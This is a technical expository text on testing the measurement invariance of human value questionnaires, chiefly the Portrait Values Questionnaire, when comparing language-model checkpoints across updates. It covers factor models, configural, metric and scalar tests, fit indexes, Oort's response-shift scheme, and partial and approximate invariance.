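# Measurement invariance of value questionnaires across AI model updates

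## Value questionnaires and the problem of comparing scores across model updates

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when respondents who are alike in what it measures tend to give the same answers, regardless of their group or when they answer. Psychologists test for it before they compare the average scores of two countries, or the scores of the same patients before and after a treatment. Researchers have begun to give large language models value questionnaires written for people, and developers keep replacing those models with newer versions. Comparing the scores of the old and new versions also depends on measurement invariance.

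Suppose a researcher gives a model two short descriptions of people who care about security, and asks on a six-point scale how much each person resembles the model. Over many runs, the answers average 4.0. After the developer updates the model, the researcher repeats the procedure word for word and the average is 4.5. The updated model may give security more importance, or it may give security the same importance but read the descriptions differently or pick the higher points of the scale more readily. The two averages are equally consistent with either explanation.

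A checkpoint is one fixed set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An update replaces one checkpoint with another. Each description in the questionnaire is an item, and each administration of the whole questionnaire is a wave. The researcher therefore has two waves, one for each checkpoint.

Clinical research offers a human precedent. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque, 2026), a study of well-being questionnaires for teachers, cites a 2016 finding by Fried and colleagues that the way items on several widely used depression scales related to depression had changed between assessments. A falling total therefore did not unambiguously mean that patients were less depressed.

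### Schwartz's theory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Several research groups have given language models the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) states three assumptions behind the theory. First, values represent the motives people need to cope with three requirements of survival: their needs as organisms, coordination with other people, and the welfare of the group. Second, values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, because pursuing one value tends to hinder pursuit of its opposite. Third, the circle is a continuum, which researchers may divide into as many or as few values as suits them.

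Schwartz's original theory divides the circle of values into ten. Security, conformity and tradition lie opposite self-direction and stimulation, while universalism and benevolence lie opposite power and achievement. Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement. A later refinement distinguishes 19 values and splits security into the safety of one's immediate surroundings and the stability of the wider society.

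The PVQ does not ask respondents to name their values. It describes people by what matters to them and asks how similar each one is to the respondent, on the assumption that people can recognise their values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. Schwartz compares three versions:

| Version | Items | Values scored | Sentences per item | Average reliability of the ten values |
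|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ21 | 21 | 10 | one or two | .57 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 10 | one or two | .64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 10 or 19 | one | .77 |

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the items for one value correlate more strongly. The short version has a low alpha, partly because it has only two items for most values. The one-sentence items of the PVQ-RR also avoid a problem that Schwartz thinks the older wording may have. A two-sentence item can combine two ideas, and a respondent may agree with only one.

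The European Social Survey has used the 21-item version since 2002. One of its two security items describes somebody who cares about living in a safe place and avoids danger, and the other describes somebody who wants a strong state that protects its citizens. The refined theory separates these two kinds of security. The mean security score could rise by half a point because the item about the state rose by one point, while the item about safe surroundings stayed the same.

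Even the simpler item needs interpretation. The documentation published by GESIS, a German social science institute, reproduces a footnote explaining that the surroundings must actually be secure, rather than feel secure. A language model could interpret the item in other ways too. One checkpoint might answer as if "safety" meant physical safety, and the next as if it meant the safety of its own outputs, a subject the developer may well have covered in training between the two.

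### Scores and centering

Respondents choose among six labelled answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey numbers these 1 to 6 in that order, so GESIS recommends reversing the numbers before scoring so that a higher number means a more important value. Studies of language models often present the scale already reversed. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models the 57-item version with 6 as "very much like me". The score for a value is the mean of the answers to its items.

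Human data help show how large half a point is. Among 54,673 people in 29 countries in 2012, the item about safe surroundings had a mean of 4.77 and a standard deviation of 1.18. The German mean was 0.19 points lower, at 4.58.

Researchers usually then center the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean rating over all the items in the questionnaire from each value score. Centered scores show how important each value is to the respondent relative to the others, and they remove any general habit of rating high or low. For a language model, the analyst has to decide what counts as the respondent. Rozen and colleagues subtracted the mean of each conversation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave the 40-item version to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol. It subtracted each model's mean, on the grounds that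 models may differ in expressive style.

Centering removes a uniform shift in ratings. Suppose the first checkpoint has a security score of 4.0 and an overall mean of 3.8, and the second rates every item half a point higher. The raw security score rises to 4.5 and the overall mean to 4.3, but the centered score stays at 0.2. If the second checkpoint instead rates only the two security items half a point higher because it interprets them differently, the overall mean of a 21-item questionnaire rises by about 0.05 and the centered security score by about 0.45. The other nine centered scores each fall by about 0.05, even though the answers behind them have not changed.

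Centering can also subtract too much. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that somebody who rates all values low may care less about values as guides to life, and they present evidence that the mean rating can reflect this. If an update made a model endorse every value more strongly, centering would hide the change. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, defends centering with a simulation in which it gave more accurate value scores under certain assumptions about what the ratings have in common. Whether centering is justified therefore depends on what the mean rating reflects, which for an updated model is part of what the researcher wants to find out. For analyses of how items relate to each other, such as factor analysis, GESIS recommends the raw ratings.

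### What an update can change

An update may add training data with different texts about safety, government or tradition, which may change what the model associates with the words in the items. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and prefer some responses over others, may change both the model's priorities and how it answers survey questions. Rozen and colleagues name both as possible sources of the value profiles they found, and suggest examining checkpoints from different stages of training to separate their effects.

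*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tracks the GPT, Qwen and Llama model families across successive releases. The value distributions of later models form tighter clusters, and post-training a base model to follow instructions also shifts the centre of its distribution. The paper interprets this shift as a redirection of the model's values. That may be right, but post-training also teaches a model to do what a prompt asks in the requested format, and a model that had only become more consistent in its answers would show tighter clusters too.

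Refusals can change a score even when no rating changes. In its analysis of the European Social Survey, GESIS treated refusals and "don't know" as missing answers. For example, a checkpoint might give 4.5 to the item on safe surroundings and 3.5 to the item on a strong state, for a mean security score of 4.0. If its successor gives the first item the same rating but declines to answer the second, perhaps because it now avoids political statements, the security score rises to 4.5.

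Default reasoning settings can matter in a similar way. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and the developer sets how much they do by default. Rozen and colleagues told their models to answer without elaborating. Even if a researcher used the same prompt at both waves, a new default could make a model deliberate over each portrait where its predecessor answered immediately.

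### The measurement model

To separate these possibilities, psychometricians write down how an answer depends on the thing behind it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the simplest version, the one-factor model:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer to item i. ξ (xi) is the latent variable, or factor, that the items have in common and that nobody observes directly, here the importance of security. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is zero. The loading λᵢ is how many scale points the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one unit. Formally, it is the covariance of Xᵢ and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero. The equation simplifies by treating the six-point scale as continuous.

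Over many respondents, the mean answer equals the intercept plus the loading times the mean of the latent variable. Invented figures show how the half-point rise can come about, if both security items have the same intercept and loading:

| | Intercept | Loading | Mean of latent variable | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Second, if security matters more | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.625 | 4.5 |
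| Second, if it rates these items higher regardless | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Second, if the items track security more strongly | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Using several items for each value makes a statistical test possible. If the latent variable rises, scores on all its items should rise in proportion to their loadings. If the checkpoint has come to interpret one item differently, only that item's score changes. But if every intercept shifts in proportion to its item's loading, the test cannot distinguish this from a real change in the latent variable. Response bias, a general drift toward one end of the scale, can produce nearly the same pattern.

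The statistical model also needs respondents who differ, since covariance requires variation. Rozen and colleagues gave each AI model the questionnaire 300 times for each style of prompt. With the plain instructions, the answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent across items for the same value. For one AI model, Gemma 2 27B, some values had no variance at the least random setting, so their correlations could not be calculated. Persona prompts, which instruct the AI model to answer as a described person, produced more useful variation across respondents.

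For a language model, the "value" ξ is whatever stable tendency the items pick up, with no claim about inner experience. The theory behind the PVQ derives values from the needs of living organisms and their groups, and a questionnaire score does not show that a model has such needs. The tendency also may not extend far beyond the questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' PVQ self-ratings with a second profile, computed from the probabilities that the models assign to ready-made replies in realistic scenarios. An earlier study with 681 human raters had linked those replies to particular values. The paper concludes that the questionnaires misrepresent how the models behave.

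### Meredith's definition

The standard formal definition of invariance appears in a paper by the psychometrician William Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh. Let X be the answers, W the latent variable and V whatever sorts respondents into groups. The answers are measurement invariant with respect to V if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

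for all values of x, w and v that can occur together, where F is the distribution of the answers given what stands after the bar. Once the latent variable is known, in other words, group membership tells us nothing more about how somebody will answer. Meredith had sex, age and ethnicity in mind but left the nature of V open, so V can equally be the wave, or the checkpoint that produced the answers.

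The definition allows groups to differ in the latent variable itself, and Meredith in fact assumes that W and V are related. Two checkpoints can therefore differ greatly in the importance they give to security while the questionnaire remains invariant, as long as the relation between the latent variable and the answers stays the same. In the one-factor model, this means equal intercepts, loadings and error variances, which together suffice for the full definition if the errors are independent and normally distributed. An invariance result applies only to the grouping studied. Meredith warns that invariance between the sexes does not imply invariance between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a result for two checkpoints under one prompt need not hold under another.

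Sühr and colleagues apply the definition to a different pair of groups, humans and language models. They liken giving a human test to a model to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. Their objection applies to any claim that a model values security as people do. Comparing scores across an update requires only that the same latent variable, human or otherwise, underlies the answers at both waves and is related to them in the same way. Researchers cannot observe that variable to check the definition directly, so they fit the measurement model to both waves and test in stages whether the item groupings, loadings and intercepts are the same.

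## The configural, metric and scalar tests

To test invariance, a researcher first writes down one model that covers both waves. Each respondent answers every item twice, so the terms of the one-factor equation take a second subscript, t, for the wave:

Xᵢₜ = αᵢₜ + λᵢₜξₜ + εᵢₜ

Let κₜ (kappa) stand for the mean of the latent variable at wave t, φₜ (phi) for its variance and φ₁₂ for its covariance between the waves. θᵢₜ (theta) is the variance of the error. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, set out the model in matrix form for patients who rate their quality of life before and after treatment. With a single factor, it implies the following:

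| Quantity | Value under the model |
|---|---|
| Mean of item i at wave t | αᵢₜ + λᵢₜκₜ |
| Variance of item i at wave t | λᵢₜ²φₜ + θᵢₜ |
| Covariance of items i and j at the same wave | λᵢₜλⱼₜφₜ |
| Covariance of item i at wave 1 and item j at wave 2 | λᵢ₁λⱼ₂φ₁₂ |
| Covariance of item i at wave 1 and item i at wave 2 | λᵢ₁λᵢ₂φ₁₂ + θᵢ₁₂ |

The extra term in the last row, θᵢ₁₂, allows an item's errors to correlate across waves. Somebody who dislikes the phrase "strong state" will rate that item low both times, however much security matters to them. Without this term, the model could account for the similarity between the two ratings only through the latent variable, which would make security look more stable than it is.

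These cross-wave covariances exist only if each respondent at wave 1 has a counterpart at wave 2. A researcher studying a language model can create such pairs by giving both checkpoints the same persona prompts. If the researcher instead runs each checkpoint 300 times with plain instructions, the runs have no natural pairing, and the last two rows of the table do not apply. The same distinction arises in research on people. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* (2023) notes that researchers usually fit a multiple-group model when the groups consist of different people, and often put all waves into one single-group model when the same people answer repeatedly. The sequence of tests is the same in both cases.

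### Setting the scale of the latent variable

The latent variable has no natural zero or unit. The predicted answers stay the same if we add 1 to every respondent's ξ and subtract λᵢ from each item's intercept, or if we double every ξ and halve the loadings. The researcher must therefore fix the scale by convention, a step known as identification, before software can estimate a unique solution. Verdam and colleagues begin by setting the latent mean to 0 and the latent variance to 1 at both waves. Van de Velde and colleagues instead set the loading of the first item to 1, so that one unit of the latent variable corresponds to one point on that item.

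The researcher cannot yet compare latent means at this stage, because both are set to 0 by convention. Once the model holds loadings and intercepts equal across the waves, the scale defined at wave 1 also applies at wave 2. The researcher can then fix the latent mean and variance at wave 1 only and estimate them at wave 2.

### The four models

Researchers usually fit four models in order. Each model after the first keeps the previous one's equality constraints and adds more. The last column gives the degrees of freedom for a four-item scale.

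| Model | Equal across waves | What the researcher may compare | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the same items go together | 15 |
| Metric | Loadings too | Latent variances, and relations between latent variables | 18 |
| Scalar | Intercepts too | Latent means | 21 |
| Strict | Error variances too | Raw means, even when the answers are ordered categories | 25 |

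A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters it estimates. Four items at two waves give 8 means and 36 variances and covariances, for a total of 44. The configural model estimates 29 parameters: 8 loadings, 8 intercepts, 8 error variances, 4 error covariances and the covariance of the latent variable between the waves. That leaves 15 degrees of freedom. The metric model estimates four loadings instead of eight but adds the latent variance at wave 2, so it gains three degrees of freedom. The scalar model estimates four intercepts instead of eight but adds one latent mean, so it gains another three. Under the scalar model, the change in the latent mean has to account for the changes in all four item means.

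If the loadings are the same before and after the update but the intercepts differ, the researcher can test whether security is still as closely related to conformity, but not whether security has become more important.

We have to test the loadings before the intercepts because an intercept depends on where we place the latent variable's zero, which is arbitrary. In the earlier invented case where the loading rises from 0.8 to 1.3, both checkpoints have an intercept of 3.2 and a latent mean of 1.0. If we move the zero point to the latent mean, the intercepts become 4.0 and 4.5, so they are no longer equal even though the data have not changed. If the loadings were equal, moving the zero point would change both intercepts by the same amount, and equal intercepts would stay equal.

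A two-item scale, such as security in the short Portrait Values Questionnaire, provides too little information for these tests. Two items at two waves give 14 means, variances and covariances, but the configural model has 15 parameters. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) notes that with two items the researcher must add restrictions, such as equal loadings for both items. The researcher can then test whether the intercepts have changed, but cannot tell which one did. The 57-item version has three items for each of its 19 values, which leaves five degrees of freedom for a configural model of one value.

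### Deciding whether the fit is worse

A model with more equalities can never fit the data better than the model it came from, so the researcher has to decide whether it fits so much worse that the equalities must be wrong. The traditional method uses the chi-square statistic, which is roughly the sample size multiplied by the discrepancy between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the added equalities hold, the increase in chi-square follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model gained. The scalar step with four items gains three, so the researcher rejects the equalities at the 5 percent level if chi-square increases by more than 7.81.

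Van de Velde and colleagues applied this test to 237 teachers, whom they surveyed three times over six months, although many missed a wave. For the ten items on negative feelings, such as distress and guilt, requiring equal loadings across waves raised chi-square by 22.35. This is below the critical value of 28.87 for 18 degrees of freedom, so the increase could be due to chance. Requiring equal intercepts as well raised chi-square by another 33.25, which exceeds the same critical value, so at least one intercept had changed.

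The chi-square statistic grows with sample size, so with a large enough sample the test will reject almost any equality constraint. Recruitment costs limit sample sizes in studies of people, but collecting 30,000 completed questionnaires from a language model is as easy as collecting 300. An intercept difference that adds an average of 2 points to chi-square at a sample size of 300 adds about 200 at 30,000. Two checkpoints are unlikely to have exactly equal intercepts on every item, so a researcher who kept adding runs would eventually reject invariance for practically any update.

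Researchers therefore also use indexes of approximate fit. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

N is the sample size and df the degrees of freedom. By convention, values below .05 indicate close fit and values below .08 reasonable fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on a baseline model in which all the variables are uncorrelated:

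CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline model. In both formulas, χ² − df counts as zero when it is negative. A CFI above .95 usually counts as good.

Researchers usually judge invariance by the change in CFI from one model to the next. This practice goes back to a 2002 simulation by Cheung and Rensvold, who added invariance constraints to two-group models and recorded the changes in 20 fit indexes. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less familiar indexes, because it depended on neither model complexity nor sample size. Researchers commonly reject the stricter model if CFI falls by more than .01. Chen's guidelines, which Van de Velde and colleagues followed, are stricter for samples of up to 300, treating a fall in CFI of more than .005 combined with a rise in RMSEA of more than .010 as a sign of non-invariance. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative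 fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data known not to be invariant and found that a CFI change of .002 worked well as a general criterion.

The choice of fit criterion can decide whether a scale passes. When Van de Velde and colleagues held the intercepts for negative feelings equal, CFI fell by .008 and RMSEA did not change. The scale would have passed under the .01 cutoff for change in CFI, but the study rejected full scalar invariance based on both chi-square and CFI.

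These cut-offs come from simulations with particular models, sample sizes and kinds of non-invariance. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews research showing that the common cut-offs do not generalize well. Some researchers use different cut-offs for ordered answers. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* (2026) examines a risk assessment for men on parole. It allowed RMSEA to change by .05 at the metric step but only by .01 at the scalar step, where it also used a CFI criterion of .002. A researcher comparing two checkpoints could set their own cut-offs by simulating answers from the fitted model, once with equal intercepts and once with a shift in the intercepts large enough to matter, and recording how much CFI falls in each case.

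Changes in fit are also uninformative when the configural model fits badly. *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue* (2026) surveyed 3,475 people twice. For anger, the configural model had an RMSEA of .206 and a CFI of .854, both far outside the usual limits. Constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 33.4 with three degrees of freedom, a clear rejection of equal loadings, but CFI fell by only .001. RMSEA even improved, from .206 to .197, because the formula now divided nearly the same misfit by more degrees of freedom. By the study's criteria, which relied on changes in fit rather than its absolute level, the loadings were invariant, even though the model described the answers poorly at both waves. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that the factor-analytic tradition encouraged researchers to neglect testing the configural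 model. This problem is especially relevant to language models, since Rozen and colleagues found that plain prompts often produced inconsistent answers to items meant to measure the same value.

### Thresholds for ordered answers

So far the equations have treated a six-point scale as continuous. Alternatively, we can assume that a continuous response, Y*, underlies each answer and follows the one-factor equation, and that the respondent picks a category according to the value of Y*. The boundaries between categories are called thresholds, written δ (delta), and a six-point scale has five. Verdam and colleagues (2015) give an example with three categories, which 20, 45 and 35 percent of respondents choose. If Y* has a standard normal distribution, the thresholds are −0.842 and 0.385, because 20 percent of the distribution is below the first and 65 percent is below the second.

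If an update lowers the second threshold to 0 and changes nothing else, the share of answers in the top category rises from 35 to 50 percent, and the mean answer rises from 2.15 to 2.30. The updated checkpoint picks the top category at lower levels of the underlying response than before. To detect such a shift, the scalar test for ordered answers usually holds thresholds equal across checkpoints instead of intercepts, which researchers set to zero.

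Y* also needs a zero and a unit. *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables* (2025) describes one solution, which is to fix the first threshold at 0 and the second at 1 at every wave. Researchers can then estimate the mean and variance of Y* and the remaining thresholds, of which a six-category item has three. According to Verdam and colleagues' 2015 paper, an item needs at least four categories before researchers can test its thresholds across waves, and at least five before they can trace a change to a particular threshold.

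Two analysts with the same data may reach different conclusions if they use different conventions of this kind. Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, show that a convention with no effect on the configural model may become a real restriction once the researcher holds thresholds or loadings equal. They derive conditions that avoid the problem for each kind of equality. In practice, researchers relax some restrictions as they add others. *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6*, a study of a short distress questionnaire in older Chinese people, first set the error variances to 1 and the latent means to 0 at both waves. It freed both at wave 2 in the next step, then set the error variances back to 1 for the strict model.

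With ordered answers, even scalar invariance does not justify comparing raw means. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) explains that the error variance affects how the latent response Y* spreads over the categories, and therefore the mean answer. For example, if a six-point item has thresholds at −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and Y* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean answer is 4.75. If the respondents become less erratic and the standard deviation halves, fewer of them land in the low categories and the mean answer rises to 4.98, even though their values have not changed. An update that made a model's answers more consistent could have the same effect.

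To measure how often this misleads researchers, Tse and colleagues simulated two groups with equal latent means, loadings and thresholds. In the worst case, three of ten items had error variances 2.25 times as large in one group. A standard test of the raw means, designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time, then produced them in up to 19.5 percent of samples. Comparisons of latent means in the scalar model were not affected, provided the items had more than two categories. A researcher who has established only scalar invariance for a value questionnaire should therefore report the latent means rather than the average ratings. Tse and colleagues also reviewed 31 studies from 2017 and 2018 that had tested invariance with ordered or two-category items, and 58 percent of them had stopped before the strict model.

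### Oort's scheme for response shift

Health researchers interpret failures of these tests as types of response shift, a change in what respondents take the items or the scale to mean. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to research on organizations and education, where it described people whose internal standards had changed between two self-ratings. Sprangers and Schwartz later distinguished three types for patients, and the psychometrician Frans Oort matched each type to a parameter of the factor model. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* (Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the scheme. The examples here are invented.

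| Type | What changes between waves | Example after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Reconceptualization | A loading is zero at one wave only | The item on a strong state no longer has anything to do with security |
| Reprioritization | The size of a loading | The item on a strong state tracks security more closely than before |
| Uniform recalibration | An intercept | The item gets higher ratings at the same level of security |
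| Non-uniform recalibration | An error variance | Ratings of the item scatter more around the level that security predicts |

The term "reprioritization" can be confusing in a study of values. Among patients, it means that some part of health, such as pain, has come to matter more to their overall judgement. If a language model comes to give security more importance than achievement, the latent variable has changed, and Oort's procedure treats this as true change rather than reprioritization. Reprioritization in Oort's sense would mean that one item had become more or less central to security itself.

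Oort's procedure has four steps. The researcher first fits the two-wave model, then holds all loadings and intercepts equal across the two waves. If the fit becomes clearly worse, the researcher looks for the parameters responsible and frees them. The last step is to compare the latent means. Testing all the constraints together in the second step reduces false alarms, which would be frequent if the researcher searched through every loading and intercept from the start.

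Verdam and colleagues used a version of the procedure for ordered answers in their 2015 study of 485 cancer patients, who completed a health questionnaire before and after starting treatment. After treatment began, patients reported fewer limitations in bathing or dressing themselves than their other answers about physical functioning implied, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. They also reported more pain than the other item on the same subscale implied, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The procedure can measure these recalibrations only relative to other items on the same subscale.

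A changed parameter also does not show why it changed. Verdam and colleagues (2021) give the example of patients whose pain ratings fall further than their ratings of other physical symptoms. The patients may have become used to pain, which would be a response shift, or they may have received painkillers. Either would lower the intercept of the pain item. Similarly, an update might teach a model to interpret the phrase "a strong state" more favourably, or it might make the model favour strong states more while leaving its other security priorities alone. The intercept would rise either way, even though the second case is a real change in what the model favours.

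The diagnosis also depends on whether the factor model is right to assume that the latent variable causes the answers. Testa and colleagues compared this model with one in which pain and fatigue help to determine quality of life, using data from 258 patients with colorectal cancer. Oort's procedure, which uses the factor model, detected a change in the loading of pain, whereas the alternative model detected no response shift. The two estimates of the improvement in quality of life were close, at 3.87 and 3.53 points out of 100. In that study, at least, the choice of model affected the finding of response shift more than it affected the estimated improvement.

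### Dividing up a change in the mean

Once a researcher has estimated the parameters, Oort's method divides the change in an item's mean into parts. The means at the two waves are α₁ + λ₁κ₁ and α₂ + λ₂κ₂. Subtracting the first from the second, and both adding and subtracting λ₁κ₂, gives

μ₂ − μ₁ = (α₂ − α₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁)

The first part is recalibration, the second comes from the changed loading, and the third is the change in the latent variable. Verdam and colleagues give the formula in their 2015 paper with κ₁ set to zero, which reduces the third part to λ₁κ₂. When the loading has changed, the division between the first two parts depends on the zero point, for the reason given above. In the invented example, the loading rises from 0.8 to 1.3 and the latent mean stays at 1.0, so the formula attributes the whole half-point increase to the loading. If the zero point is moved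 to the latent mean, the formula attributes the increase to the intercept instead. The third part is zero in both versions.

Although the formula is exact, the researcher can use it only after deciding which items stayed the same. Suppose a security scale has four items, each with a loading of 1 at both waves. After an update, the means are as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Scale mean |
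|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second checkpoint | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

The scale mean has risen by 0.7. If items 1 to 3 are anchors, meaning that they work the same way at both waves, the latent mean has risen by 0.5. Item 4 has risen by 0.8 more than the latent mean, so its intercept has increased by 0.8, which adds 0.2 to the mean of the four-item scale.

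If item 4 is the anchor, the latent mean has risen by 1.3. The other three items should also have risen by 1.3 but rose by only 0.5, so their intercepts have each dropped by 0.8. These drops lower the scale mean by 0.6, which again leaves a rise of 0.7. Both accounts reproduce all the means exactly, but the importance of security rises more than twice as much in this one as in the other.

Most analysts would choose items 1 to 3 as anchors, because this account needs one changed intercept instead of three. A search that starts from full equality would also free the intercept of item 4 first, since this alone restores a perfect fit. The choice assumes that only a minority of the items have shifted, which Sébille and colleagues list as an assumption of the method in general. They add that most respondents must have shifted in the same items and in the same direction. The first assumption is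 often reasonable for patients, who may come to judge one symptom differently, but an update can affect many items at once. If items 1 to 3 all ask about personal safety, and the developer has trained the new checkpoint not to claim bodily needs, its answers to all three would be lower than its concern for security warranted, and item 4 would be the right anchor.

Sometimes counting the changed intercepts does not help. If two items had risen by 0.5 and two by 1.3, either pair could serve as anchors, with two changed intercepts each time. In 2021, Verdam and colleagues described a similar tie between items on family relations and friendships, where freeing either intercept improves the fit equally and makes it unnecessary to free the other. They recommend deciding based on what is known about the patients and their treatment. The equivalent for an updated model would be knowing what the developer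 trained it on, but outside researchers often lack that information.

### The limit of the scalar test

In the four-item example, at least one item moved differently from the rest. If the intercepts of all the items shift in proportion to their loadings, the shift cannot be detected from the answers.

Suppose that between the waves every intercept rises by c times the item's loading, for some number c, while the loadings and the latent mean κ stay the same. The mean of item i at the second wave is then

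(αᵢ + cλᵢ) + λᵢκ = αᵢ + λᵢ(κ + c)

The right-hand side is the mean the item would have if its intercept had not changed and the latent mean had risen by c. Variances and covariances, as the table at the start of this section shows, involve neither intercepts nor latent means, so they are identical in both cases. The same holds for each individual answer. Replacing ξ with ξ + c has exactly the same effect as adding cλᵢ to the intercept:

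(αᵢ + cλᵢ) + λᵢξ + εᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ(ξ + c) + εᵢ

The two explanations therefore imply the same distribution of answers, so neither fit indices nor more respondents can separate them. Treating the answers as ordered categories does not help either, because lowering all the thresholds of each item by cλᵢ has the same effect as raising the latent mean by c.

When item means shift in proportion to their loadings, the scalar model holds the intercepts equal and attributes the whole shift to the latent mean. It fits perfectly whether the latent mean or the intercepts changed. Passing the scalar test is therefore good evidence against changes confined to particular items, but no evidence against a general shift in how the checkpoint answers, if that shift is proportional to the loadings.

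If all the loadings are equal, the scalar test cannot detect a checkpoint that rates every item half a point higher, because a rise in the latent mean would produce the same shift. If the loadings differ, the test can in principle detect it, because a rise in the latent mean would raise the items in proportion to their loadings. But the difference may be small. With loadings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a rise of 0.625 in the latent mean would raise the items by about 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56, all within about 0.06 of half a point. The chi-square test would detect this discrepancy in a very large sample, but researchers with large samples tend to disregard chi-square because it is so sensitive. Even if they took the result seriously, a few unrelated changes in individual items could have produced it.

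The metric test also cannot detect an update that multiplies all the loadings of a factor by the same number, because the change appears in the metric model as a change in the latent variance. If a checkpoint exaggerates the differences between personas in its ratings, the personas would appear to have more varied values.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs information from outside this set of items, or items whose scores would differ depending on which explanation is correct. A reverse-keyed item could work, because greater agreement with everything would raise its score, while a real increase in the value would lower it.

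### Partial and approximate invariance

When the scalar test fails, the researcher can still compare the waves under partial invariance, where some items keep equal parameters across waves and others may differ. Van de Velde and colleagues freed the intercepts of two of their ten items on negative feelings, "scared" and "distressed". "Scared" fell from 2.51 to 2.14 and "distressed" from 2.60 to 2.28. The model then no longer fit significantly worse than the metric model. The researchers followed a common recommendation to keep at least two invariant items per factor.

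An item with a free intercept stays in the model, but its mean no longer influences the estimate of latent change, so a short scale may leave little evidence for that estimate. *Psychometric refinement of the study-related perfectionism scale in Chinese adolescents* (2026) tested a four-item scale on 133 students who completed it twice in seven weeks. Equal loadings were acceptable, but equal thresholds for all four items were not, as they raised chi-square by 37.15 with 16 degrees of freedom. When the researchers held thresholds equal for only two items, the increase was 11.53 with 8 degrees of freedom, which could be due to chance. They had chosen those two items for their stability in the same data. Anchors are often chosen this way, but agreement between two items shows only that they moved together. In the tied example above, each pair of items would pass such a test, yet one pair would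 give a latent change of 0.5 and the other 1.3.

Searching for items to free also risks overfitting the model to one sample. Verdam and colleagues advise researchers to free parameters in several different orders and to trust the changes that recur. With a language model, the researcher can also choose the anchors using one set of personas and test them on another.

Partial invariance assumes that some items have not changed at all, whereas approximate invariance allows every item to change slightly. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), an editorial on comparing scores for human values and attitudes, lists both approaches. To test approximate invariance, the researcher uses a Bayesian model in which the difference between an item's two intercepts has a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance. For example, a prior variance of 0.01 gives a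 standard deviation of 0.1, so most intercepts are expected to change by less than 0.2 points. The model can then allow for many small changes without the researcher having to decide which items to free.

The prior favours small intercept changes on all items over a large change on one. In the four-item example with a large sample, it would put the latent increase near 0.7, with intercept changes of about −0.2 for items 1 to 3 and +0.6 for item 4. This third answer equals the rise in the raw scale mean because, with equal loadings, the method averages over the items. Averaging is sensible when the items have drifted by small amounts in both directions, since the drifts largely cancel out. Here the change in item 4 is six times the prior standard deviation, a strong sign that the researcher should treat the item separately. But if all four intercepts had drifted upward by 0.1, the method would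 estimate no change in the intercepts and add 0.1 to the latent mean.

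## Invariance in surveys of human values

Researchers have run these tests on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) many times with human respondents. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) used answers to the 21-item version from 47,537 people in 25 countries, taken from the second round of the European Social Survey in 2004 and 2005.

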